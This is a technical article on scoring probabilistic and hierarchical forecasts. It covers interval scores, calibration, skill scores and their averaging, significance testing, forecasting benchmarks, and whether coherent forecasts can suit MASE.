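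The logarithmic score, another common proper score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It can rank two badly wrong forecasts differently from the weighted interval score. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turned out to be 190, the first with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, and the second with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. The first has the better logarithmic score, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. The second has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles were closer to 190. Bracher and colleagues argue that closeness matters more when a hospital is planning beds, but that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences.

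### Calibration and sharpness

All these scores combine calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens, so 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals, checks calibration at one stated probability. It is easy to explain, but forecasts with the right coverage can still be poor. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose uncertainty changes from one period to the next and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval:

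| How the interval is set | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution given the latest value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| From the long-run distribution, ignoring the latest value | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| To minimise average width at 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last method has the right coverage and the smallest average width, so it would be chosen on those two figures alone. But it shrinks the interval to a single point when uncertainty is highest and compensates with higher coverage at calmer times. The interval score penalizes this because the misses in uncertain periods are large.

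The reverse also happens. In the 2016–17 season of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting contest, one statistical model's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes, and another's covered 100%. Bracher and colleagues report that the second model had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 against 0.35 percentage points, although its coverage was further from the target. The two models' intervals had similar widths, but the first model incurred larger penalties.

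The probability integral transform (PIT) checks calibration across the whole distribution. It is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no larger than the actual outcome y. An outcome of 44 has a PIT of 0.74 under a normal forecast with mean 42 and standard deviation 3.04. If forecasts of a continuous quantity are calibrated, a histogram of their PIT values is roughly flat. Distributions that are too narrow produce a U shape, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. If the forecasts are usually too high, the values pile up near zero. A central 90% interval covers the outcome when the PIT lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so the interval's coverage is the share of PIT values in that range.

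Counts complicate both checks. If monthly demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.6, an outcome of zero has a PIT of 0.55. Even a perfect forecast cannot produce a lower value, so the histogram needs a correction for counts. The 5% and 95% quantiles are 0 and 2, and demand falls within this range 98% of the time, so correct 90% intervals would look too wide. Coverage is closer to 90% for annual counts because they are larger. Coverage well below 90% is a more serious sign of a problem for monthly counts than for continuous data.

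### Scores that grow with the level, and the M4 scaling

For a normal distribution, the expected score of a correct 90% interval is 4.13 times the standard deviation of the forecast error. If monthly errors are independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the annual error, and therefore the annual interval score, is √12, or about 3.5, times the monthly one. For the random walk in the previous section, the score for the next year is about 25 times that for the next month. All these forecasts are as good as they can be, so the scores grow only because of the size of the quantity being forecast.

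Averaging raw scores over all levels therefore gives most weight to the annual forecasts, which have the fewest outcomes. Bracher and colleagues defend a similar imbalance between large and small US states, arguing that an error of 200 deaths matters more than an error of two. That argument is weaker for the levels of one series, because the annual total counts the same deaths as the monthly figures.

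When eleven months of the year have passed, a forecast for the year's total is the December forecast plus a known number. Adding a constant to both ends of the interval and to the outcome leaves the interval score unchanged, so the December and yearly scores are identical and need no scaling to be compared.

The M4 competition, a 2018 contest with 100,000 series, divided the interval score by the seasonal denominator of MASE. The result is the mean scaled interval score (MSIS), which *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) writes out in full:

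$$\mathrm{MSIS}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l_{T+i},u_{T+i};y_{T+i})}{\frac{1}{T-\ell}\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-\ell}|}$$

The M4 competition used 95% intervals, so each unit by which an observation falls outside its interval adds a penalty of 40. The organisers also reported the absolute difference between each method's coverage and 95%, according to MOFC's *M4 competition* page. Researchers still use both measures on the M4 data, for example in *Convolutionally Low-Rank Models with Modified Quantile Regression for Interval Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

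MSIS has the same problem across levels as MASE because they share a denominator. If errors are normal and the 95% intervals are correct, the expected MSIS is 5.86 times the expected MASE of the median forecast. For the random walk with a seasonal lag, one-step MSIS therefore rises from 1.7 at the monthly level to 4.4 at the annual level, although every interval is correct.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, report results for a method they refined after the contest. Its coverage was close to 95% at each frequency, but its MSIS was about three times as high for yearly series as for monthly ones. The last column below gives the expected MSIS of correct intervals if the series at each frequency were random walks with normal changes, over the same number of steps:

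| Series | Steps forecast | Coverage: distance from 95% | MSIS | MSIS for correct intervals on a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 0.2 points | 25.8 | 10.6 |
| Quarterly | 8 | 0.6 points | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Monthly | 18 | 0.5 points | 8.1 | 5.0 |

The forecast horizon alone would make the yearly score about twice the monthly one, because the yearly forecasts extended six years ahead but their errors were scaled by changes over one year. Growth probably explains some of the rest. Castle and colleagues found that most M4 series grow by a fairly stable percentage with occasional large shocks. The denominator for a growing series includes many small changes from when the series was smaller, while the errors reflect its present size. M4 also used different series at each frequency, so the table does not compare monthly and yearly scores for the same series.

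The stated coverage must match the penalty too. Castle and colleagues submitted 90% intervals to the contest, although the penalty assumed 95%. For a normal distribution, this mismatch raises the expected score by about 6%, even if the 90% intervals are perfect.

### How correct months produce a wrong year

Monthly intervals can be correct while the annual interval built from them is far too narrow. The monthly intervals don't show whether errors in different months are positively correlated, as they often are when the forecasts have the same origin. For example, if the model underestimates the current level of sales, its forecasts will probably be too low in all twelve months.

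Suppose the twelve monthly errors are normal with the same standard deviation σ, and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. This would happen if 30% of each month's error variance came from one shared mistake. The variance of the error in a k-month total is:

$$k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\,0.3\,\sigma^2=k\sigma^2\,\big(1+0.3(k-1)\big)$$

If the errors are independent, only the first term remains. For a year it is 12σ², but the true variance is 51.6σ², so the true standard deviation is 2.07 times the assumed one. An interval meant to extend 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre extends only 0.79 true standard deviations and covers 57% of outcomes instead of 90%.

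| Length of period | True standard deviation ÷ assumed | Coverage of the "90%" interval | Expected interval score compared with the correct interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.00 | 90% | same |
| Two months | 1.14 | 85% | 2% worse |
| Quarter | 1.26 | 81% | 7% worse |
| Four months | 1.38 | 77% | 13% worse |
| Half-year | 1.58 | 70% | 25% worse |
| Year | 2.07 | 57% | 56% worse |

The choice of score changes how serious this mistake looks. The annual median is unaffected, so MASE does not change. The expected CRPS gets only 9% worse, because it averages over all quantiles and those near the middle are still nearly right. The 90% interval score gets 56% worse, and the 95% interval score used in M4 nearly doubles. Researchers who use different scores could therefore disagree about whether the same annual forecasts have a problem.

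A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of months is a fairly strong assumption. If only neighbouring months are correlated, at 0.3, annual coverage is 81%. But a random walk gives worse results than the example because its forecast errors accumulate, which makes the errors for months 11 and 12 almost the same. An annual interval that ignores this correlation covers 43% of outcomes, and its expected score is about double that of the correct interval.

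Negative correlation has the opposite effect and makes the annual interval too wide. Customers who stock up in January may buy less in February, so the errors in the two months partly cancel. If errors in neighbouring months correlate at −0.3 and the rest are uncorrelated, the annual interval covers almost 99% of outcomes, and the extra width makes its expected score 21% worse than it should be.

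Adding up the lower and upper ends of the monthly intervals does not give a correct annual interval, because it assumes that the monthly errors are perfectly correlated. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the resulting interval covers 99% of outcomes and scores 34% worse than the correct one.

*Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a section of an OTexts textbook, recommends simulating many possible futures from the fitted model and adding up each one. Its example simulates 10,000 six-month paths of Australian monthly gas production and finds the distribution of their totals. The months in each total must come from the same path. Forecasting software may offer whole paths separately from prediction intervals that treat each step on its own. Nixtla, for instance, documents both, with a simulation function for the paths. Simulation reproduces only the correlations in the model, so if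 the model leaves out uncertainty in its estimate of the level, the simulated totals will also leave out the error that this estimate causes in every month.

Another way is to forecast the total directly. *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates* (2020) does this for businesses that collect hourly data but need forecasts of totals over weeks or months. An annual model's interval comes from past annual errors, which already include any correlation between the months. An annual base forecast may therefore be well calibrated when the bottom-up forecast is not, although it has few past errors for estimating the interval's width.

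Some reconciliation methods assume independence. Corani and colleagues multiply the distributions for the shortest periods as though they were independent, then update the result with the forecasts for longer periods. They call modelling correlations an important problem for future work. For collections of series, Comiskey also starts from independent distributions, then adjusts the distribution of each total so that its mean matches that of a direct forecast. With a normal distribution, this shifts the centre without changing the width.

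Reconciliation can also make intervals too narrow by counting the same evidence more than once. In the quarterly example with structural weights, the reconciled annual forecast was the average of three totals, each with an error variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the average has a variance of 4/3. But all three totals forecast the same year, and an unexpected recession would make all of them too high. In the extreme case where their errors are identical, the variance stays at 4, and a 90% interval based on 4/3 covers only 66% of outcomes. Diagonal weights can therefore produce a good point forecast, but an interval based on them may be too narrow.

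A smaller problem remains even with a full covariance matrix, because forecasters estimate the matrix from limited data and then treat it as known. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* found that allowing for uncertainty in the estimate consistently improved prediction intervals on three sets of tourism data, while point forecasts performed about as well as before. The method replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

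### How little a few years reveal

Someone who suspects that their annual intervals are too narrow would naturally check their coverage. With n independent outcomes and true coverage p, the standard error of the observed coverage is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 annual outcomes, the observed coverage of 90% intervals has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Intervals with true 90% coverage will contain 17 or fewer of the 20 outcomes, an observed coverage of 85% or less, about a third of the time. Intervals with only 80% coverage will contain at least 18 about one time in five. Twenty years are enough to reveal coverage as low as 57%, but five are not, because such intervals still contain at least four of five outcomes 29% of the time. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 900 independent outcomes.

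The interval score uses more information from each outcome, but it is also unreliable over a few years. In the shop example, the interval of 39 to 43 has an expected score about twice that of the correct interval. Yet it has a 53% chance of scoring better than the correct interval in any single year, because its score is up to six units lower on ordinary outcomes and far higher only on extreme ones.

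Moving the forecast origin one month at a time adds little evidence because the annual periods overlap. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) treats all errors for one target year as a single cluster when forecasts reach at most one year ahead, so the number of separate years matters more than the number of errors.

Pooling many series makes the estimate of coverage more precise only if their intervals do not all miss together. *EpiFlow* calculates coverage for each date as the share of locations whose outcome fell inside the interval, and a new wave of infection could push outcomes in many locations above their intervals at once. If misses in different series have a correlation of 0.1, the coverage of 90% intervals across 1,000 series in the same year has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, roughly the same as for ten independent outcomes.

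## Skill relative to the base forecast

A skill score measures how much better a forecast scored than a reference forecast of the same outcomes. In studies of reconciliation, the reference is usually the base forecast at the same level, so the skill score shows whether making the forecasts coherent also made them more accurate at that level. Dividing by the reference forecast's score cancels the units and the MASE denominator.

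### Ways to write the improvement

Let S be the forecast's score and S_ref the reference's, with lower scores better and zero perfect. The usual skill score is one minus their ratio:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A score of 6 against a reference score of 8 gives a skill of 0.25, a 25% reduction. Some papers report the ratio S/S_ref, here 0.75, as a "relative score". Others report the percentage difference, (S − S_ref)/S_ref, which is −25% here, so a negative number means an improvement.

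This scale is lopsided. Halving the score earns 0.5, doubling it costs 1, and multiplying it by ten costs 9. Corani and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the mean of the two scores:

$$\text{symmetric skill}=\frac{S_{\text{ref}}-S}{(S_{\text{ref}}+S)/2}$$

The result lies between −2 and 2, and it only changes sign when the two forecasts swap places. A symmetric skill of s corresponds to a cut of 2s/(2 + s) in the score:

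| Symmetric skill | Score ÷ reference score | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −100% |
| 1.22 | 0.24 | −76% |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | −57% |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | −22% |
| 0 | 1 | none |
| −0.40 | 1.50 | +50% |
| −0.80 | 2.33 | +133% |

Converting symmetric skill to a percentage cut in the score is exact for one pair of scores but not for an average. For example, two series with symmetric skills of 2 and −0.4 have an average skill of 0.8, which converts to a cut of 57%. Their scores fell by 100% and rose by 50%, so the average cut is 25%. The average cut is never larger than the converted figure. Corani and colleagues report skills of 0.80 and 1.22, averaged over many series, for annual forecasts of car-part sales, so the converted figures of 57% and 76% are upper limits on the average cut.

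With n pairs of scores, many studies take the geometric mean of the ratios:

$$\text{skill}=1-\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{S_i}{S_{\text{ref},i}}\right)^{1/n}$$

With a geometric mean of the score ratios, halving the score on one series and doubling it on another cancel out. Averaging symmetric skill gives nearly the same result when all the ratios are close to one, because symmetric skill is then almost equal to minus the logarithm of the ratio. For a ratio of 0.80, symmetric skill is 0.222 and minus the logarithm is 0.223. The two differ more for large changes because only the logarithm is unbounded.

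### One adjustment, three skill scores

In the quarterly example, minimum trace reconciliation with structural weights raised the quarterly forecasts and lowered the annual one from 50 to 45.67. If the actual quarterly values are 12, 13, 10 and 12, the half-years total 25 and 22, and the year totals 47.

| | Quarters | Half-years | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, base | 1.25 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
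| Mean absolute error, reconciled | 0.35 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Cut in the error | 72% | 33% | 56% |
| Symmetric skill | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The skill score is much higher for quarters than for half-years mainly because the base forecasts differ in accuracy. The reconciled forecasts differ much less, because the forecaster made only one adjustment and all three are the same forecast added up in different ways. The half-year base forecasts were only 1 unit off, which left little room for improvement.

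Skill shows a different pattern against other reference forecasts. One is the bottom-up forecast, which is 42 for the year. Another is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the third year of the history used for MASE (10, 13, 8 and 10, a total of 41).

| Reference forecast | Quarters | Half-years | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecast at the same level | 72% | 33% | 56% |
| Bottom-up | 72% | 73% | 73% |
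| Same period of the previous year | 76% | 78% | 78% |

The reconciled forecasts look almost equally good at every level when compared with either of the last two references. The large differences in the first row come from the base forecasts.

### Choosing the reference

The base forecast is the right reference for someone who already has forecasts at each level and wants to know whether to adjust them. It is a poor reference for comparing levels, because each level's base forecast comes from a different model, fitted to a different amount of data. A weak base forecast also inflates skill. If an annual model's errors are 50% larger than those of a competent annual model, a reconciled forecast that matches the competent model gets a skill of 33%. If the base forecast is the best possible, no method can have a positive expected skill, so a skill near zero may mean that the base forecasts are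 good.

In real data, the choice of reference method can change the skill score greatly. For the annual interval score on car parts, Corani and colleagues report a symmetric skill of 1.22 for their method relative to the base forecasts, but only 0.25 relative to a simpler reconciliation that assumes normal distributions. The method's forecasts and the outcomes are the same in both comparisons, so the simpler reconciliation evidently also achieves most of the gain over the base forecasts.

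Bottom-up forecasts are a useful second reference because they are already coherent. Skill relative to them shows whether the longer-period models contributed anything. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) lists bottom-up results beside its own, so readers can calculate skill against either reference. Its series are linked by sums and by ratios, such as immigrants per foreign resident in each Swiss canton. Its best method cuts the CRPS by 9% for Swiss immigration and 3% for Australian tourism relative to the base forecasts, and by about 4% and 6% relative to bottom-up. The order of the two datasets reverses because bottom-up improved on the base forecasts for immigration but was worse than them for tourism. The cuts relative to bottom-up come from dividing one relative score by another, which is exact here because the paper uses geometric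 means.

A naive forecast is the usual reference when there is no base forecast to improve on. The seasonal version has the advantage of adding up across levels, because repeating last year's twelve monthly values also repeats last year's total. If each level instead repeats its own latest value, the monthly forecasts sum to twelve times the December value, which generally differs from last year's total. For the random walk described earlier, the optimal monthly forecasts equal the latest value and so have no skill over the naive forecast, but their sum has a skill of 25% over last year's total. If the naive annual forecast were twelve times the December value, the skill would be zero at both levels.

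Even with a coherent reference, some differences in skill between aggregation levels are unrelated to the forecasting method. In the earlier example of steadily growing sales, the best forecasts have a skill of about 67% for months and 90% for years relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

### Averaging over series and levels

With many series, a forecast's scores can be divided by the base forecast's scores either before or after averaging. Dividing the totals lets the series with the largest scores dominate the result. Averaging the ratios gives every series equal weight, but a single series can then dominate the average if the base forecast's score for it is very small.

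Suppose a method halves the score on nine series, from 10 to 5. On a tenth series it scores 2, where the base forecast happened to score 0.1 or, even more luckily, 0.001:

| Way of averaging | Tenth base score 0.1 | Tenth base score 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the total scores | 48% better | 48% better |
| Mean of the ratios | 145% worse | about 200 times as large |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 28% better | 15% worse |
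| Geometric mean, ratios limited to 0.01–100 | 28% better | 15% better |
| Mean symmetric skill | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Extreme ratios distort the geometric mean much less than the ordinary mean, but they can still affect it, so *fev-bench* uses the limits in the fourth row.

The mean of ratios also favours whichever method is the reference. If a new method halves the error on one series and doubles it on another, the mean ratio is 1.25, so the new method looks 25% worse than the old one. With the new method as the reference, the old one looks 25% worse. Davydenko and Fildes recommend a geometric mean of relative errors instead.

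Changing the reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A has errors of 1 and 4 on two series, and method B has errors of 2 and 2.5. If the reference's errors are 1 and 10, the mean ratios are 0.70 for A and 1.13 for B, so A ranks first. If they are 10 and 1, the mean ratios are 2.05 for A and 1.35 for B, so B ranks first. With the geometric mean, the reference's errors cancel when A is compared with B, so A ranks first in both cases. *fev-bench* notes that they cancel only while no ratio reaches the limits.

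Tiny reference scores are most common at the annual level, where a one-year test gives each series a single error. If two equally accurate methods have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected ratio of their mean absolute errors over twelve months is about 1.05, which makes the method in the numerator look 5% worse. With one annual error per method, the expected ratio is infinite because the error in the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. The geometric mean of the ratios does not favour either method, but over 100 independent series its standard error is about 17% for annual forecasts, compared with 3% for monthly ones. The errors of base and reconciled forecasts are usually correlated, which reduces both standard errors.

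When the data are counts, two methods can both have zero error, which makes the skill ratio zero divided by zero. If monthly demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.6, for example, two methods that both forecast the median, zero, are exactly right in 55% of months. For annual demand, with a mean of 7.2, no single forecast is exactly right more than 15% of the time. Counting these ties as zero skill therefore pulls the monthly average skill towards zero much more than the annual average.

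Studies often average over levels as well. In the quarterly example, the error reductions of 72%, 33% and 56% at the three levels average 54%, while summing the absolute errors of all seven forecasts before calculating the reduction gives 59%. The choice makes little difference here but can matter elsewhere. Corani and colleagues weight their six levels equally, and for car parts the annual level supplies three-quarters of the average MASE skill relative to the base forecasts, although it has one outcome per series compared with twelve at the monthly level.

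A single study may calculate skill in more than one way. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* uses a ratio of totals for the squared error and the energy score, but a geometric mean of per-series ratios for the CRPS and the interval score. It averages each series' scores over many forecast origins before taking those per-series ratios, which makes tiny denominators much less likely. Because the two methods differ, a 5% gain in the energy score is not directly comparable with a 5% gain in the CRPS.

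### When a proper score gives an improper skill score

A skill score built from a proper score can still reward a forecaster for reporting something they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper. The reason is that the reference's score depends on the outcome too. Dividing by it gives extra weight to outcomes that the reference predicted well:

$$E\!\left[\frac{S(F,Y)}{S_{\text{ref}}(Y)}\right]=\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{S_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,S(F,y)$$

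Here p(y) is the probability that the forecaster gives to outcome y, and F is the distribution they report. If S is proper, the expected ratio S(F, y)/S_ref(y) is best when F is proportional to p(y)/S_ref(y), rather than equal to p(y).

Suppose a forecaster believes that next year's sales will be 40 with probability 40% or 50 with probability 60%, and the base forecast is the single number 42. The base forecast's CRPS will be 2 if sales are 40 and 8 if they are 50. Dividing each probability by the corresponding CRPS gives weights of 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 0.6/8 = 0.075, so the forecaster maximizes expected skill by reporting a probability of 0.2/0.275 = 73% for sales of 40. That report has an expected skill of 45%, compared with 16% for the honest forecast, even though the honest forecast has the better expected CRPS.

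The symmetric form has this problem even if the reference's score is the same for every outcome, because it rewards erratic forecasts. If the base error is always 4, a method with errors of 2 and 2 has an average symmetric skill of 0.67, while a method with errors of 0 and 4 has the same mean error but an average skill of 1. Geometric means of single-outcome ratios reward erratic forecasts even more, since one perfect forecast makes the product zero unless the ratios have a lower limit.

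This matters little when a study averages both scores over many outcomes before dividing, because no single outcome can then change the reference's average much. It matters more when each ratio is based on one outcome. Corani and colleagues' skill scores are of this kind at every level, because they calculate skill separately for each series and each number of steps ahead in a one-year test, then average the results. Anyone who tunes a method to maximise average skill may unintentionally distort its forecasts in the same way. Tuning on the underlying proper score avoids this.

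### Testing whether the improvement is real

Both forecasts face the same outcomes, so a test should work with the difference between their scores for each outcome, d_t = S_ref,t − S_t. If an unexpected boom spoils both forecasts, most of its effect drops out of the difference. When the two methods' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a tenth of the variance it would have if the scores were independent. The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test for equal accuracy, divides the mean difference by its standard error:

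$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}}$$

The estimate V̂ must allow for correlation between neighbouring differences, which is strong when annual periods overlap. In the quarterly example, n is 1 at the annual level, so no test of the 56% cut is possible.

Even with ten years of outcomes, the reconciled forecast must beat the base forecast in nine of them to be significantly better under a simple sign test at the 5% level, since eight wins could easily be luck (p = 0.11). If the 120 months in the same period were independent, 72 wins (60%) would be enough. A study can therefore find a significant improvement in the monthly forecasts but not in the annual ones, even when the true improvement is the same.

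Researchers usually compute a confidence interval for the skill score by resampling the data and recalculating the score each time. The interval reflects only the variation in what they resample. *fev-bench* resamples its 100 forecasting tasks with replacement 1,000 times and reports 95% intervals for each pair of models. These intervals show whether a lead would hold with a different choice of datasets, but not whether it would hold in a different year, because each task keeps its original test periods.

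Biswas and colleagues instead resample blocks of forecast origins, which keeps neighbouring periods together and treats time as the source of uncertainty. They then repeatedly remove the worst method until the remaining ones don't differ significantly at the 5% level. Only their best method remains for Swiss immigration, which has 30 origins. For Australian tourism, with 40 origins, the base forecasts also remain because the best method's 3% advantage over them is too small to eliminate them.

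Other studies test ranks. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, for example, tests whether the methods' mean ranks across series differ. One extreme ratio can't dominate such a test, but a method that is slightly better on most series and much worse on the rest will still rank ahead.

### Rankings at higher levels in the M5 data

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, measured directly how well rankings repeat. The M5 was a 2020 contest to forecast 28 days of Walmart sales, with 42,840 series on 12 levels, from one product in one store up to all sales together. They split the product series at random into two halves, ranked 50 leading entries on each half, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They repeated this for 76 splits. In a second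 test, they kept all the series and compared the rankings for the first and last 14 days. With MASE, the correlations were:

| Level | Two halves of the series | First and last 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| One product in one store | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| One department in one store | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| One store | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| All sales, by day | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| All sales, 28-day total | 0.66 | – |

Rankings generally became less stable with aggregation, though unevenly. The last 14 days are also further from the forecast origin, so the second column reflects a longer horizon as well as a different period.

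These levels combine products and stores, not periods, so they are only an analogy for months and years. Only the last row also sums over time, replacing 28 daily outcomes with one. Summing over time lowered the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.66 for MASE, but from 0.80 to 0.66 for RMSSE, the squared-error version. Temporal hierarchies probably have the same problem, because a ranking based on a few large totals depends heavily on how those totals happened to turn out.

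Weighting levels equally also made the average score less reliable. When Hewamalage and colleagues averaged MASE within each level and then over the 12 levels, the correlation between halves was 0.70, compared with 0.99 when they pooled all the series and the thousands of product series dominated. An equal-weight average over months, quarters and years may likewise depend mostly on its least reliable level.

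### Skill scores in current benchmarks

Skill scores are now used most in benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models, which learn from large collections of series and forecast new ones without further training. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) introduced *GIFT-Eval*, a benchmark with 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, frequency and forecast horizon. They divided each model's scores by those of the seasonal naive forecast and ranked the models by their average rank on the CRPS. *$t_0$* (2026), which presents a new forecasting model, describes the current procedure. It divides each task's MASE and CRPS by the seasonal naive forecast's score on that task, then takes the geometric mean over all 97 tasks. Google's TimesFM-3.0 leads with a relative CRPS of 0.456, a skill of 54%.

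*fev-bench* defines skill as one minus the same kind of geometric mean. A model that fails to produce a forecast gets the seasonal naive score, and therefore zero skill, on that task. By September 2026 its leaderboard compared 29 methods, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

As *This Time is Different* (2025) sets out, these benchmarks scale errors twice. To compute MASE, they divide a model's errors on each series by the seasonal naive forecast's past errors on that series. They then divide the model's MASE on the dataset by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE in the test period. The first denominator cancels if the dataset has only one series, but with many series it acts as a weight, so series with smaller past seasonal naive errors count for more.

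A model usually shows more skill on distributions than on point forecasts. The first released version of $t_0$ has a skill of 51% on the CRPS and 28% on MASE in GIFT-Eval. In *fev-bench*, Amazon's Chronos-2 has a skill of 47% on the scaled quantile loss and 36% on MASE. One likely reason is that the seasonal naive method is a weaker reference for distributions than for point forecasts.

Papers still differ in how they average results and which reference forecast they use. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses the geometric mean of ratios for GIFT-Eval, but weights datasets by size for a collection of older competitions. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the effects of interventions, uses *fev-bench*'s skill formula but with the latest value as the reference forecast.

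The choice of base forecast affects skill differently at different frequencies. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, repeating the latest value had a CRPS 58% worse than the seasonal naive forecast on monthly data, but 5% better on quarterly data. An automatic ARIMA model, a standard statistical method, had a skill of 23% on monthly data and 18% on quarterly data relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Relative to repeating the latest value, its skill would be roughly 52% and 13%. The gap between the two frequencies would grow from 5 percentage points to about 39, even though the model's forecasts are the same.

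Long periods also have little weight in these averages. GIFT-Eval's 22,974 yearly series form a single dataset and count as one of its 97 tasks. *fev-bench* has four yearly datasets, seven monthly and 22 hourly. The *fev-bench* rankings stay nearly identical when each group of frequencies gets equal weight, which is reassuring when choosing a model. However, four datasets are few for judging skill on yearly data.

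The yearly, quarterly and monthly series in these benchmarks are mostly different series rather than one series aggregated to different levels. Some datasets appear at several frequencies (GIFT-Eval's 23 datasets become 55 when counted by frequency), but the benchmark scores each version as a separate task and does not require the forecasts to add up. If a model has more skill on the monthly tasks than on the yearly ones, the reason may be that the base forecast is easier to beat on the monthly series.

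## Which scores suit forecasts that must add up

The forecasts with the best expected score at each level may not be coherent, meaning that they may not add up across levels. *On the Evaluation of Hierarchical Forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2022) offers practical advice on scoring coherent forecasts. It covers the scale and units of the series, sparsity (many zero values), the forecast horizon, the use of several test windows, and decisions with more than one objective. All of these matter when comparing monthly and annual forecasts of one series.

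Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes also accept scaled absolute errors such as MASE. Kolassa agrees with most of their advice, noting that much of it applies to any collection of series, but disputes this point in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* Kolassa objects that the median minimizes expected MASE, and medians, like other quantiles, generally don't add up across levels. Kolassa therefore recommends squared error for coherent point forecasts unless the predictive distributions are symmetric.

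### Two skewed quantities and their total

Kolassa's example has two quantities that each follow a Gamma(2,1) distribution, which allows only positive values, has a mean of 2 and has a long right tail. The best forecast of their total depends on the score and on how the two quantities move together:

| Score | Best forecast of each | Sum of the two | Best for the total, independent | Best for the total, correlation 0.78 | Best for the total, correlation −0.66 |
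|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error, MASE | 1.678 | 3.356 | 3.672 | 3.420 | 3.828 |
| MAPE | 0.693 | 1.386 | 2.674 | 1.667 | 3.556 |

If the quantities are independent, their total follows a Gamma(4,1) distribution, which gives the best forecasts directly. For the correlated cases, Kolassa simulated a million pairs, using a copula to link the two distributions. A copula is a function that sets how quantities move together without changing their separate distributions.

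Strong positive correlation brings the median of the total close to the sum of the medians. If the two quantities rose and fell together perfectly, their medians would add up exactly. Negative correlation makes the total less skewed, so its median moves towards the mean of 4. The separate distributions are the same in all three cases, so they are not enough to determine the best median forecast of the total.

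The cost of insisting on coherence is small here. For independent quantities, the expected absolute errors are:

| Forecasts | Each / total | Error for each | Error for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median at each level, not coherent | 1.678 / 3.672 | 1.052 | 1.541 |
| Medians added up | 1.678 / 3.356 | 1.052 | 1.562 |
| Means | 2 / 4 | 1.083 | 1.563 |
| Coherent compromise | 1.77 / 3.54 | 1.054 | 1.545 |

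The compromise has the smallest sum of the three expected errors of any coherent forecast, and its error is within 0.3% of the best possible at both levels. Kolassa mentions this kind of constrained minimisation for MAPE but thinks anyone who wants it is confused about their aim. Because the increase in error is so small, a forecaster who needs coherent numbers and whose organisation reports MASE could reasonably choose the compromise.

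The loss from adding up medians grows with the number of periods. Twelve independent Gamma(2,1) months have medians that sum to 20.1, while the median for the year is 23.7. Forecasting the sum instead of the yearly median raises the expected absolute error for the year by about 26%. Forecasting means raises the error by 3% for the months and only 0.2% for the year, so means give coherent forecasts with little loss of accuracy, even when the score is MASE. The increase is larger for slow-moving products. In the earlier Poisson example, forecasting the mean of 0.6 instead of zero raised the monthly error by about 10%.

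The distribution of the totals has to be symmetric too. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely, with half-year sales of 9 and 9, 10 and 11, or 11 and 10. Each half-year has a symmetric distribution with median 10. But the annual totals are 18, 21 and 21, so their median is 21, while the half-year medians add up to 20.

Skewness also affects reconciliation. If the base forecasts are the correct medians, 1.678 for each of the two quantities and 3.672 for the total, the total exceeds the sum of its parts by 0.32. Reconciliation with structural weights corrects this gap as if it were forecast error, moving the forecasts to 1.757 and 3.514. Some of the incoherence between base forecasts may come from the choice of summary statistic, especially if the forecasting models minimise absolute error.

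### Choosing the summary after the distribution

Kolassa proposes forecasting a coherent joint distribution first, then taking point forecasts from it. With simulated paths like those described earlier, the point forecast at each level is the average across paths for squared error and the median for MASE.

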